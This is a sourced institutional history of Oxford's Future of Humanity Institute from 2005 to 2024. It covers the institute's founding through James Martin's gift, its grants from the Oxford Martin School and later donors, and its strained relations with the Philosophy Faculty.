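# The Future of Humanity Institute and the Oxford Martin School, 2005 to 2024

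## How did a donation to Oxford in 2005 create the Future of Humanity Institute?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford from 2005 until 16 April 2024. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it and was its only director. Its researchers came from philosophy, computer science, mathematics, economics and other fields, and they studied what they called big-picture questions for human civilisation. Many of these questions concerned advanced artificial intelligence or existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. According to its closing statement, FHI was established "initially for a 3-year period", but it lasted almost nineteen years.

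FHI's short first term came with its first grant, from the James Martin 21st Century School, an Oxford body that funds research across disciplines and that took the name Oxford Martin School (the School) in 2010. The School was only months old when it made the grant, and it owed its existence to one donor.

### James Martin's gift

James Martin was born in Britain but had spent most of his career in the United States. He studied physics at Keble College, Oxford, from 1952 to 1956, and made his fortune by writing, lecturing and consulting on information technology. His 1977 book *The Wired Society* anticipated the personal computer and the internet, and by 2005 newspapers were calling him a guru.

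At the start of June 2005 Martin came to Oxford for the launch of the school named after him. *Technology guru sets up 21st Century School* (Garner, 2005) traced the idea to a meeting between Martin and John Hood about three years earlier in Bermuda, where Martin had a home. Hood later became Oxford's vice-chancellor, the head of the university, and took up the idea as soon as he arrived. Martin had already paid for an Institute for Science and Civilisation at Oxford, which the new school absorbed.

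Martin told Garner that American universities would look mainly for technological answers to the century's problems, and that Oxford and Cambridge would be better at the human side. Guinnessy (2005) reported in *Oxford tackles the future*, for *Physics Today*, that Martin also believed academics had become too specialised. These views made him unusually likely to pay for a group that had no obvious department.

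Accounts of the gift's size differ. In 2005, The Independent's *Computer pioneer gives Oxford £60m to solve the world's biggest problems* and Guinnessy both reported £60 million, which Guinnessy converted to $100 million. Newman's *Gods in the machines to usher in new age of leisure* (2010) also gave $100 million but converted it to £66 million. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Tom Ough, puts the total at over £70 million. If Martin fixed the gift in dollars, the fall of the pound between 2005 and 2010 would explain much of the difference. The 2005 reports are better evidence of what Oxford announced at the time.

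Whatever the exact sum, the donation was exceptional. *Dr James Martin*, the Oxford Martin School's biography of its founder, calls it the largest benefaction in the university's more than 900-year history. The Independent was a little more cautious in 2005, noting that the Wolfson Foundation had given Oxford £75 million, though over 40 years.

### A hub with changeable spokes

The yearly income mattered more than the capital to the researchers who hoped to benefit. Oxford invested the £60 million endowment to produce about £3 million a year (5%) in perpetuity, and this income had to support the whole School.

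*New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, a 2005 notice on CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal, describes how the School planned to organise itself. A central hub would consist of a director, a small administrative staff and around ten James Martin Fellows from inside and outside the university. The "changeable spokes" around it would be research institutes, each with its own subject. Early examples included an institute on the future of the mind under the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, an institute of ageing and an environmental change institute.

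The School funded these institutes for three years at a time, based on project outlines with clear objectives. The one exception was Martin's earlier Institute for Science and Civilisation, whose role was to bring together the others' work.

FHI was one of the spokes, so it was temporary from the start. Martin's endowment was permanent, but an ordinary institute had no permanent claim on it. When a grant ran out, the School could move the money to another subject, and an institute that wanted to continue had to win a new grant or find other donors. Renewal was possible. The School paid for a sister programme on the ethics of biology from June 2005 until September 2012, according to the University of Oxford's *Institute for Science and Ethics*. It also extended FHI's grant, but nobody at FHI could count on that in 2005. Ough describes the first grant as enough for a few people for three years,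 and those who took the jobs had to accept temporary contracts.

### How Bostrom obtained a share

Bostrom was already at Oxford. His *CV* lists a British Academy postdoctoral fellowship in the Faculty of Philosophy from 2003 to 2005, and then a year as a fellow of Martin's Institute for Science and Civilisation. He had been writing about existential risks since the beginning of the decade.

That subject was hard to fund through the usual routes. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist by background and one of FHI's first researchers, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He explains that academic funders prefer research with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and a clear disciplinary home, and that FHI began with none of these.

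Bostrom learned of Martin's plans through Julian Savulescu, another Oxford philosopher. Both men worked on the ethics of human enhancement, the use of medicine and technology to raise people's abilities beyond what health requires. Bostrom then went to the university's development office, which deals with donors, and argued that the new money should cover his interests too. This account comes from Ough, who warns that the details are hazy after twenty years.

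Ough also tells a more dramatic story, which he presents as FHI lore. Bostrom is supposed to have sat next to Martin at one of Oxford's dinners for its biggest donors. In Ough's longer account, *the misfit prodigy*, Bostrom talks earnestly about existential risk and an FHI veteran remembers Martin as "blown away". The dinner may well have happened, since the two men knew each other. Martin put Bostrom in a documentary he produced in 2006. But Ough heard the story from the institute's own people, long afterwards, and the founding makes sense without it, because Bostrom had a colleague who knew of the plan and an office to apply to.

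Heather Bradshaw-Martin, then at the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, helped him set up the institute. Sandberg's report reproduces a page of her notebook on which she tried out possible names.

### The first statement of purpose

Bostrom put up a web page for the new institute before it had its own site or any staff to list. On that page the Future of Humanity Institute, under the short-lived abbreviation OXFHI, declared its aim of becoming "humanity's best effort at understanding its own long-term prospects". It would look for points where a moderate investment of resources could bring very large benefits, and it would begin with four research programmes:

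- global catastrophic risks, including how probable they are and whether there are cost-effective ways to reduce them
- maximising human potential through science, medicine and technology
- the ethics and public perception of human enhancement
- the impacts of future technologies, among them artificial intelligence and molecular manufacturing (building things atom by atom).

Two of the four programmes were about enhancement. Artificial intelligence, the subject that later made FHI famous, was one example in the fourth. FHI worded its mission more modestly over the next few years. By October 2008 it promised on its website only to bring "excellent scholarship" to big-picture questions, a version that Sandberg calls blander.

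FHI's job within the School was to look for long-term and overarching issues, while the other institutes worked on more specific topics. Ian Goldin, the School's director in those years, pressed all the institutes to show how their research could change anything outside the university. Sandberg remembers this as the "so what?" question and says the School was happy to pay for policy work abroad when an institute answered it well.

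Martin took a personal interest in FHI. Sandberg writes that Martin's role "cannot be overstated", and that he spoke up for FHI whenever he visited Oxford. Martin thought this century would make or break civilisation, which was close to Bostrom's own view. Sandberg is an insider writing a farewell, but records from the time are consistent with his account. The Program on the Ethics of the New Biosciences' *BEP Newsletter* (2006) reported in November that FHI and its sister programme had held a party at St Cross College in October to thank the people who had helped to start them and to welcome Martin and his wife Lillian. In 2010 Martin told Newman that he expected computers eventually to design machines more intelligent than themselves, a possibility that FHI's staff were already studying.

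### The School that paid and the Faculty that housed

Two Oxford bodies supported FHI: the School and the Philosophy Faculty. The School selected the project and paid for it, but had no central physical base. An Oxford press officer told Guinnessy that it was "a virtual school in a way". The Faculty was FHI's administrative home. It held the researchers' posts, its members sat on the panels that appointed them, and grants reached FHI through an account within the Faculty. On a website for its work on catastrophic risk, FHI described itself as part of both bodies. The June 2006 *BEP Newsletter*, from its sister programme, the Program on the Ethics of the New Biosciences, had earlier described it more exactly as a "fellow James Martin Project at the Philosophy Faculty". Because the posts were in the Faculty, the School could stop paying without closing FHI. Any donor who took the School's place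 would still have to work through the Faculty.

### The first three years

FHI moved into Littlegate House, an office building on St Ebbe's Street in central Oxford, where it shared space with the Uehiro Centre. Sandberg writes that for a long time the institute "incubated inside and alongside" the Centre.

The institute had three salaried researchers besides the director. Bostrom told Ough that he wanted brainpower above all, and a willingness to work where no clear method yet existed. He did not have full control over hiring, however. When Sandberg applied, members of the Faculty interviewed him, and he explained some neuroscience and mentioned that he could design websites. He started in January 2006. According to the Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, Rebecca Roache arrived the same year to work on enhancement, and Rafaela Hillerbrand and Nicholas Shackel followed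 in December.

That makes four people for three salaries, probably because Sandberg's first post was formally at the Uehiro Centre. The University of Oxford Philosophy Faculty's *Anders Sandberg* lists him as a researcher there for 2006 and 2007, and at FHI only from 2007. The two centres shared a building and a Faculty, so the distinction can have made little difference to his daily work.

His post at the Centre was on ENHANCE, FHI's first major project. The project ran from 2006 to 2008 with European Union funding and a coordinator in Bristol. According to the project record at CORDIS, its researchers were to examine technologies that might improve cognition, mood, athletic performance and lifespan, and to help policymakers deal with them. The Oxford group, which combined FHI and the Uehiro Centre, was responsible for cognition. In May 2006 it met colleagues from Stockholm at St Cross College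 for a workshop on the subject.

ENHANCE suited the institute's early interests, but FHI also needed the money. Sandberg says the researchers produced the "deliverables" that the grant required and used the protection it gave them to work on questions they cared about more. They also felt obliged to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic. Between November 2005 and July 2007 FHI counted 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and 5 books, a lot for so small a group. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this work may have served the grants more than the mission. In a comment he reprints, the institute blames the lack of unrestricted money and of any guarantee of future funding, which forced researchers to "chase academic funding pots". Under the three-year design, they had to secure their next grant, so they could not spend all their time on subjects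 that few funders recognised.

FHI held a workshop on research methods in March 2006, and another in May 2007 on whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a human mind into a computer. Its largest event was a conference on global catastrophic risks at Oxford's Saïd Business School from 17 to 20 July 2008. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Conference* page, the programme included nuclear terrorism, pandemics, asteroids, social collapse and the role of the insurance industry. Artificial intelligence was only one of several topics. The participants included Joseph Cirincione, the president of a foundation that works against nuclear proliferation, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligent machines. Martin also attended. In the same year Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays that Bostrom edited with the astronomer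 Milan Ćirković.

Sandberg regards the conference as a milestone in turning scattered work on such risks into an academic field. *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, a University of Oxford case study for the national assessment of British research, cites the conference, its participants from outside academia and its press coverage as evidence of what Oxford philosophy had achieved. The conference took place in 2008, when the institute's original three-year term was due to end.

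## How much did the Martin School pay, and when did its funding end?

The School paid about £2.5 million over roughly ten years, in two grants. The first went to FHI and ended in 2012. The second went to the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology (FutureTech), which Bostrom directed from the same offices, and ended in 2015.

### The accounts

The figures come from a footnote in Sandberg's final report. The first grant, with its extensions, was worth £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. FutureTech brought in another £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014, and a private donor added £225,000. FHI's other large funder in these years was the insurance company Amlin.

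| Source | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The School, grant to FHI | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| The School, through FutureTech | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private individuals | before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| Total | | £4.16 million |

Sandberg puts the School's share of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 at 60%, with 20% each from Amlin and private donors. This matches the sums, as the School's £2.5 million is 60% of the £4.16 million total. He does not make clear whether the £760,000 from individuals includes the £225,000 for FutureTech. If it does not, the total rises to about £4.39 million and the School's share drops to 57%.

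This total omits some research grants, including the European Union's money for ENHANCE and a Leverhulme Trust grant for work on population ethics. It also omits two large awards from 2015, although they fall within the period. The School's share of everything FHI raised must therefore have been lower than 60%.

The first grant, spread over seven years, came to less than £200,000 a year, which helps explain why the early institute was so small. FutureTech brought about £400,000 a year, so the School doubled its yearly spending on Bostrom's researchers at about the time it stopped paying FHI directly.

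### Two end dates

The Oxford Martin School has published two different dates for the end of its support. According to its web page *The Future of Humanity Institute*, direct funding ended in 2012 and new donors carried on the work. But in an October 2018 news item, *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute*, the School wrote that it had funded the institute until 2015.

The first date probably refers to FHI's own grant and the second to FutureTech's, which would reconcile them. Other School documents support this. *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology* gives 2011 and 2015 as the start and end of FutureTech's grant. *Ideas into Action*, the School's report on its first ten years, has separate entries for FHI, funded from 2005 to 2012, and FutureTech, funded from 2011 with no end date yet.

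These documents confirm when each grant ended, but it is still an inference that the 2018 news item counted FutureTech as money for FHI. The School had already described FutureTech as the institute's own programme in *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015), which supports the inference.

Sandberg says FutureTech's money ended in 2014, but other sources suggest it ended in 2015. FHI's academic manager told Beckstead (2014) that two large projects, which he did not name, supplied more than 80% of FHI's income (*A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*). One would end in August 2015 and the other in April 2016. They were almost certainly FutureTech and the Amlin collaboration. Sandberg may have been counting by academic years and meant 2014–15. *Ideas into Action* mentions events from September 2015 and shows FutureTech as still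 running, so the money may have lasted a few months beyond August.

### Why the School moved on

In *Ideas into Action*, Goldin called the School a "kickstarter" for experimental research. He wrote that many of its programmes had become independently funded institutes, which allowed the School to concentrate on new ideas. The School also required that a project could not have gone ahead without its support, so an institute's case for another grant weakened as it got better at finding other donors.

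The School reported that it had raised and invested £50 million in 45 teams between 2005 and 2015, an average of about £1.1 million each. FHI and FutureTech each received slightly more than the average. The School also reported that its support had helped researchers obtain "a further £184m", which it described as 268% leverage. That percentage is correct only if the £184 million includes the School's own £50 million, so other funders probably contributed about £134 million.

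The end of FHI's School funding was not unusual. The School lists ten institutes that it began funding in 2005. School funding for FHI and its sister programme ended in 2012. Four of the others stopped receiving the School's money before FHI did, and four were still receiving it in 2015. The School's general policy is enough to explain why FHI's direct grant ended, without any falling-out.

Martin's death cannot explain the end of the funding either. The Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin, 1933* (2013) records that he died in June 2013. The direct grant had already ended by then, and FutureTech kept its funding for another two years. When he died, FHI did lose the donor who had spoken up for it at Oxford.

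### Did the matched-funding challenge pay for FutureTech?

In March 2009, during the financial crisis, Martin offered the School a second large sum, $50 million, to match what other donors gave for new research within a year. According to the School, 30 donors took up the offer. Their gifts and Martin's came to $100 million and funded 19 projects.

FutureTech, which appeared a few months later, was not one of the 19, and neither was any FHI project. The James Martin 21st Century School's *Special edition summer newsletter 2010* (2010) identifies all 19 winners, which were 15 new institutes and programmes and four new projects within existing institutes.

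The School approved FutureTech separately and announced the decision on 26 August 2010, in *New integrative research to be developed on future technologies*, without mentioning a matching donor. The £225,000 private gift was in any case far too small to match a £1.2 million grant.

The challenge may have helped indirectly. The School wanted FutureTech to draw on its Institute for the Future of Computing, one of the 19 winners, and named that institute's co-director, Bill Roscoe, to lead FutureTech alongside Bostrom. The physicist David Deutsch was the programme's senior adviser.

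### FutureTech and the turn to artificial intelligence

FutureTech started work in 2011. It had its own name and grant, but Beckstead noted that it shared FHI's director and premises, and he called both FHI for simplicity. An online announcement, *New AI risks research institute at Oxford*, called it "roughly a spin-off of FHI" focused on the risks of AI and nanotechnology.

Like FHI, the programme recruited through the Faculty, and its jobs were short-term. One notice, *James Martin Postdoctoral Research Fellowship*, offered £29,249 to £39,257 a year to study the social and economic effects of new technology, for one year full-time or two years part-time. In early 2012, Ó hÉigeartaigh advertised another fellowship, on the long-term future of machine intelligence.

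FutureTech's best-known study estimated how easily computers could take over different occupations. Carl Frey, a researcher on the programme, developed a new method for this with Michael Osborne, a machine-learning specialist in Oxford's engineering department. In 2013 they concluded that 47% of jobs in the United States might be at risk of automation over the next two decades. Sandberg calls the claim widely cited and also misunderstood. In 2015, the year Bostrom's grant ended, the School began funding a separate programme on technology and employment under Frey and Osborne. It therefore continued to fund the part of FutureTech with the most immediate policy use.

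FHI had started turning towards AI before the FutureTech money arrived. By 2010 its project on cognitive enhancement was ending, and the researchers had decided that the subject would matter less in the coming years than catastrophic risks and AI. Bostrom had also begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book.

In January 2011 FHI held its first conference specifically on AI, the Winter Intelligence Conference, and circulated an early manuscript of Bostrom's book among the participants. One of the speakers was Demis Hassabis, who had recently co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

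FHI then hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Alexander Tamas paid for Dewey's fellowship. Tamas may also have been the private donor behind FutureTech's £225,000, though Sandberg does not name that donor.

Vincent Müller, a philosopher who came to FHI because of FutureTech, was responsible for much of the success of its later AI conferences. In December 2012 FHI held a meeting on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that could match people across most kinds of mental work. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a keynote at another conference in September 2013.

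Even so, FHI was short of money. In November 2012, John Maxwell IV's *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute* reported that FHI was paying Armstrong and Sandberg from unassigned funds until it could find grants for them.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) examines how machines might exceed human intelligence and why people might struggle to control them. It became a bestseller, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it. The School presents the book as part of FutureTech's research, with good reason. According to Beckstead, the project due to end in August 2015 paid Bostrom's salary and FHI's core costs. If that project was FutureTech, the School was supporting Bostrom while he finished the book that brought FHI its next funders.

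### Amlin, and a budget about to run out

Amlin's funding was the first replacement for the School's direct grant. The company worried that insurers all relied on the same few models of catastrophe risk. If those models shared a flaw, the whole industry could make the same mistake at once, as banks had done before the financial crisis of 2007–08. FHI and Amlin announced their collaboration in May 2013, according to the Timelines Wiki, and by 2015 they had produced a scoring system for this kind of systemic risk. Sandberg believes it was the Oxford philosophy department's first collaboration with industry. He also admits the work was not a natural fit for FHI, which later passed it on to the Institute for New Economic Thinking at Oxford.

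By April 2014 FHI was spending about £700,000 a year and employed 12 people directly, nine of them researchers. A researcher cost about £55,000 a year in salary, rent and other basics, or £77,000 with travel, events and a share of the administration. FHI had only about £100,000 in reserves and general funds. It had no guaranteed grant income after April 2016, and nothing yet to replace the money for Bostrom's salary. Beckstead was an FHI researcher at the time and warned that he might have judged it too favourably, but the dates and sums he recorded fit Sandberg's accounts well.

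### The money after *Superintelligence*

The gap closed in 2015. In July the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, awarded nearly $7 million for research on making AI safe. Musk and the US grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded the awards. The largest went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI strategy under Bostrom. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists it at $1.5 million, and the School reported it as £1 million. Two other FHI researchers, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Owain Evans, won smaller grants, and Sandberg gives a total of $1.8 million for FHI's researchers.

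The European Research Council then awarded €2 million for a project on how to make decisions when the risks are deeply uncertain, and whether there is a better guide than the precautionary principle. In December the Leverhulme Trust gave £10 million for a new centre on the future of intelligence. Most of that money was not FHI's, since the centre was at Cambridge and had four universities as partners. The institute's *Annual Review 2016* reports that FHI won part of the grant and raised £1.4 million in new pledges that year. FHI had grown by a third, to about 24 people, including research associates and support staff.

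Open Philanthropy soon became FHI's most important funder by far. In March 2017 it recommended a grant of £1,620,452 for general support. FHI planned to put £1 million of this into its unrestricted reserves, which then stood at about £327,000, and to spend the rest on junior staff. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that academic grants were hard to predict, and that larger reserves would let FHI offer jobs without waiting for a grant decision. Its list of FHI's other current funders did not include the School.

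Beckstead, who had left FHI in late 2014, investigated this grant for Open Philanthropy, and later the much larger one of 2018. He knew the institute well, but he was also a former employee. He thought a substantial part of FHI's most valuable work came from Bostrom, whose own research was already funded, so extra money might bring steadily smaller benefits.

According to the School's news item, the 2018 award was worth up to £13.3 million, with £6 million up front and more to follow as FHI recruited staff. Open Philanthropy recorded a maximum of £13,428,434 over three years, for work on AI, biosecurity and broader strategy. It was the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. The up-front payment alone was more than twice what the School had paid FHI and FutureTech in ten years.

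FHI could spend part of the award only by hiring, which required the Faculty to process new appointments. The Faculty's limited capacity and later freeze left a large part of the grant unspent.

Open Philanthropy made other grants for particular purposes. It lists $939,263 for doctoral students, as well as $1,586,224 and, in 2021, a further $3,121,861 for the Research Scholars Programme, a training scheme for young researchers. In November 2021 it recommended $400,000 for FHI's administrative costs. According to the Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute*, the $400,000 went through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity outside the university.

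### The remaining link with the School

FHI and the School stayed on good terms after the grants ended. In December 2015 both still described the School as FHI's "parent organisation", and in an announcement on its website, the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) quoted Bostrom referring to "the Future of Humanity Institute at the Oxford Martin School". In October 2016 FHI held a workshop and public talk in the School's building.

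Goldin, who had directed the School for almost all the time it funded FHI, left the post in September 2016, according to LittleSis. Charles Godfray, a biologist, was director by the time of the 2018 donation and said he was delighted by it. The School described its remaining connection with FHI as "close collaborative links" through research, policy work and public events. It now lists FHI and FutureTech among its former programmes.

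## How did the institute fare inside the Faculty of Philosophy?

From 2017 FHI had more money than ever, but could spend it only through the Faculty. Relations between the two had been strained since at least 2011 and worsened after 2018. From 2020 a freeze restricted FHI's hiring and fundraising.

Most testimony about this quarrel comes from FHI's side, chiefly from Sandberg's report and Ough's interviews with former staff. Ough asked to interview Chris Timpson, who became the Faculty's chair in 2018, but Timpson declined to comment. The university answered Ough's detailed questions with its earlier short statement on FHI's closure, which does not discuss the quarrel. The Faculty does not appear to have published its own account. Ough discloses that *Asterisk*, the magazine he was writing for, receives money from Open Philanthropy, as FHI did, but he reports criticism of Bostrom as well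 as of Oxford.

### What the Faculty controlled

The Faculty's strongest power was over appointments. Sandberg writes that because its appointment panels included outsiders, FHI in its early years had to choose people whose work other academics would understand. It was "nearly impossible" to appoint senior researchers whose home discipline belonged to another faculty, or people who had not held the usual postdoctoral posts at elite universities. Sandberg says the second restriction sometimes kept FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. These limits hurt FHI more than they would have hurt an ordinary philosophy project, because most of its staff were not philosophers.

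The institute also had to pay new staff within Oxford's salary structure, however generous the donor. In *the misfit prodigy*, Bostrom describes a Yale law graduate who came as an unpaid intern to do office chores and later became a junior administrator, a job that paid "next to nothing, because of university salary rules". Sandberg's report identifies him as Carrick, evidently the Carrick Flynn shown in its photograph of the AI governance team.

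The short contracts, on the other hand, suited FHI. According to Sandberg, dismissing someone at Oxford was "basically impossible", so FHI hired people for two or three years and then decided whether to keep them. It offered an extension to perhaps 30% of them. This let FHI take a chance on unusual candidates, but it also created a lot of work for the Faculty. If all of the roughly 40 people at FHI's peak had been on such contracts, 13 to 20 contracts would have run out every year, each requiring an extension or a new appointment. An institute staffed this way would also shrink quickly if it could not replace the people who left.

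Even a small grant could stall and take a lot of administrative work after the funder and the university had approved it. In the case that Sandberg describes, both had approved the grant, but FHI's administrators had to read and write 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account within the Faculty before anyone could spend it. One of them jokingly defined a unit of work, "the Oxford", as 308 emails. At five minutes each, the emails would have taken about 26 hours. Sandberg does not give the grant's date or amount, and staff probably remembered the case because it was unusually bad.

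### Growth to about 40 staff

The Faculty had to do more of this work as FHI expanded. Allan Dafoe, a specialist in AI governance, joined in 2017 and set up a programme on how governments and companies should manage AI. This became FHI's largest team. In 2018 the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt launched the Research Scholars Programme, whose members stayed for two years. FHI also began paying for doctoral students that year. Another team worked on biological risks. Staff could create their own subgroups and run them with wide autonomy.

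FHI had about 24 people in 2016 and around 40 just before the pandemic, not counting interns, summer fellows and academic visitors. Sandberg calls October 2019 the "point of maximal density" and reproduces a floor plan of Littlegate House from that month. People fitted desks into every space they could find, and research meetings were standing room only.

Ough writes that FHI had become larger than the Faculty that housed it, but he gives no figures. The online discussion *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* quotes Sandberg, who compares Oxford to a coral reef full of crannies where colourful fish can hide. In his comparison, FHI was a fish that "grew too big for its hole" and could enlarge the hole only by upsetting its neighbours.

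FHI's own organisation did not keep up with its growth either. Its founders had given little weight to structure, plans or hierarchy, which worked while the institute had only a handful of people. Sandberg concedes that a larger institute needed a proper internal structure and better delegation, and that FHI "somewhat failed" to build them.

### What counted as good work

Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty's "currency" was widely cited, peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world".

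FHI's success with donors widened this difference. The papers it had written for its early grants were at least a kind of work the Faculty could recognise. As FHI attracted money with fewer conditions, its researchers, who did not have to teach, came under less pressure to publish in the traditional way. By the usual measures of a philosophy department, FHI might reasonably have seemed to be getting richer and less scholarly at the same time. A don in another department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for it".

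The Faculty and FHI also disagreed about what a post was for. Bostrom described the Faculty's approach as hiring someone to teach ancient philosophy and, when that person retired 40 years later, hiring a replacement to do the same. FHI wanted to change its staff whenever its research questions changed. Bostrom was caricaturing the Faculty, but a department that teaches the same courses every year does need continuity.

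It is hard to blame the Faculty's bureaucracy alone, because the Global Priorities Institute, another young research group concerned with very large questions, belonged to the same Faculty and outlasted FHI. Ough considers that institute "less zany" than FHI and easier for other academics to understand. Its survival suggests that the Faculty could tolerate an institute of this kind, at least if it looked more like a normal academic group.

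### The case against Oxford and the case against FHI

Every former FHI employee who spoke to Ough believed that the Faculty or the university had designed its restrictions to stifle the institute. Several said that relations worsened after Timpson's arrival. Bostrom would not discuss individuals, but he described a series of new rules and procedures meant to "throw sand into the gears", and said he wished he had "pulled the plug" on FHI in 2019 or 2020. A former member of his team said in *the misfit prodigy* that FHI had lost a new hire because the Faculty moved too slowly. One alumnus wondered whether jealousy played a part.

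The delays are well attested, but the motive is much less certain. Neither Ough nor Sandberg cites a document showing that anyone at Oxford meant to damage FHI. The staff inferred the intention from how the rules affected them, but an overworked office that had lost patience with a difficult group might have acted in much the same way.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed FHI's administration in the early 2010s, put much of the blame on FHI in a post written after the closure on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good. His main criticism, which Ough quotes, was that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

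Ó hÉigeartaigh supported this with a story from 2011. When he arrived, FHI's staff regarded the Faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who blocked everything they wanted to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting him once a month to go through FHI's plans. Nearly all of them turned out to be possible, although FHI sometimes had to follow a process it had been ignoring or inform someone it had left out. These omissions had been giving the administrator a lot of extra work. Once they stopped, he regularly worked overtime to help FHI meet deadlines. He even worked on Easter Monday to help a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport with a visa problem.

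In Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, Bostrom was right to defend FHI's intellectual independence, and sometimes suffered for it. But Bostrom was also stubborn about matters that had little to do with independence, such as fonts and expensive cups, and too often treated the Faculty as an opponent. This used up goodwill that FHI needed for more important disputes.

Ó hÉigeartaigh worked at FHI for about four years, so he was not there for the rapid growth or the freeze. He accepted that by then the hostility may have been too entrenched for monthly meetings to resolve. But his evidence shows that one person was able to settle at least one serious dispute with the Faculty by cooperating.

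Ough also heard about smaller offences, each of which left someone in the Faculty with a problem to sort out. University staff criticised FHI's people for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, and the Faculty ended up paying the monthly charges.

Sandberg accepts part of the criticism. Under the heading "Where we failed", he writes that FHI did not invest enough in "university politics and sociality" to form a stable relationship with the Faculty. FHI several times made serious mistakes in messages to other parts of the university because it misjudged how people there would take them. Elsewhere he describes FHI's last years as "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", so he had no reason to exaggerate FHI's faults.

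Much of this responsibility fell on the director. By all accounts Bostrom spent little time on relations with the Faculty. He usually came in in the afternoon and worked into the small hours, and colleagues were reluctant to disturb him. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations posts and was at times his executive assistant, told Ough that she knocked on his door only seven or eight times in five years. In *the misfit prodigy*, Carla Cremer, a former research scholar who became a critic of FHI, calls his leadership autocratic. She thought his stubbornness, though good in a philosopher, was bad in the head of an institute with political problems to manage.

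### The Covid-19 forecasting grant

At the start of the pandemic, FHI's researchers set up the Epidemic Forecasting Project. According to Sandberg, it provided analysis for officials in several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. Jan Kulveit, who led the work, then wanted to produce medium-range forecasts for the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. A philanthropic funder offered to pay for this, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have gone towards hiring outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

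Kulveit told Ough in *the misfit prodigy* that the crisis and academic grants moved on different timescales, and that he began to worry about the other risks FHI studied. His account gives no sign that anyone was trying to harm the institute. If the aim was to warn people before the second wave, the offer probably came before the freeze that Ough dates to late 2020. In that case, the university's ordinary procedures stopped the project, rather than any special measure against FHI.

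### The freeze

Sandberg writes that the Faculty imposed a freeze on fundraising and hiring "starting in 2020". Ough attributes the hiring freeze to the university and says it came as a shock to FHI. The institute could take on no new staff or research scholars, apart from occasional exceptions that it negotiated. But in 2019 some of the staff had listed possible threats to FHI's existence in a shared document. *the misfit prodigy* quotes a veteran who remembered that many people suggested some kind of administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze.

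The whole university was saving money at the time, which might explain the freeze. BBC News' *Coronavirus* reported that the vice-chancellor, Louise Richardson, had told staff of a recruitment freeze for an initial 12 months. She still listed frozen recruitment among the university's savings in October 2020, in the University of Oxford Gazette's *Vice-Chancellor's Oration 2020* (2020).

But that freeze covered internally funded posts, as the student newspaper Cherwell reported in *University staff applicants not informed of hiring freeze before applying*. The University of Oxford's recruitment rules described the controls as a way to manage "University-funded staff numbers and salary costs". FHI relied heavily on outside donors, so stopping its appointments would have saved the university comparatively little, and stopping its fundraising would have saved nothing. The general freeze may have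 made it easier to restrict FHI, but it cannot explain why the restrictions extended to donations or why they were still in force in 2022.

No one at Oxford has publicly explained why FHI had a freeze of its own. The Faculty's limited capacity to process appointments might be a reason to limit hiring, but it is a weaker reason to refuse donations, unless the Faculty expected every new donation to bring more posts to administer.

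FHI tried to bypass the Faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to make the case for more autonomy to the vice-chancellor. Staff told Ough that this "did not go down well" with Oxford. Ough does not date the request or say what Open Philanthropy told the vice-chancellor. The university might understandably have resented a major donor getting involved in how it governed one of its own departments.

### Departures

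In 2021 Dafoe's team left Oxford and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it did so "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" imposed by the Faculty's administration. This is FHI's explanation, and the team may have had other reasons. FHI lost its largest group at a time when it could not freely recruit another.

Cotton-Barratt resigned in August of the same year. He addressed his letter to Bostrom and shared it with FHI's staff and some of its allies. Ough, who has read it, describes it as gentle in tone and serious in substance. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff. He also wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that the institute had suffered as a result.

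The letter later reached the Faculty, though Cotton-Barratt did not send it there. Bostrom told Ough he thought it was well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm". He blamed effective altruism's culture of extreme openness, and said the letter "set us back administratively by about a year". Cotton-Barratt said in 2024 that he had hoped to help FHI improve, and that Bostrom had done "a great job building FHI".

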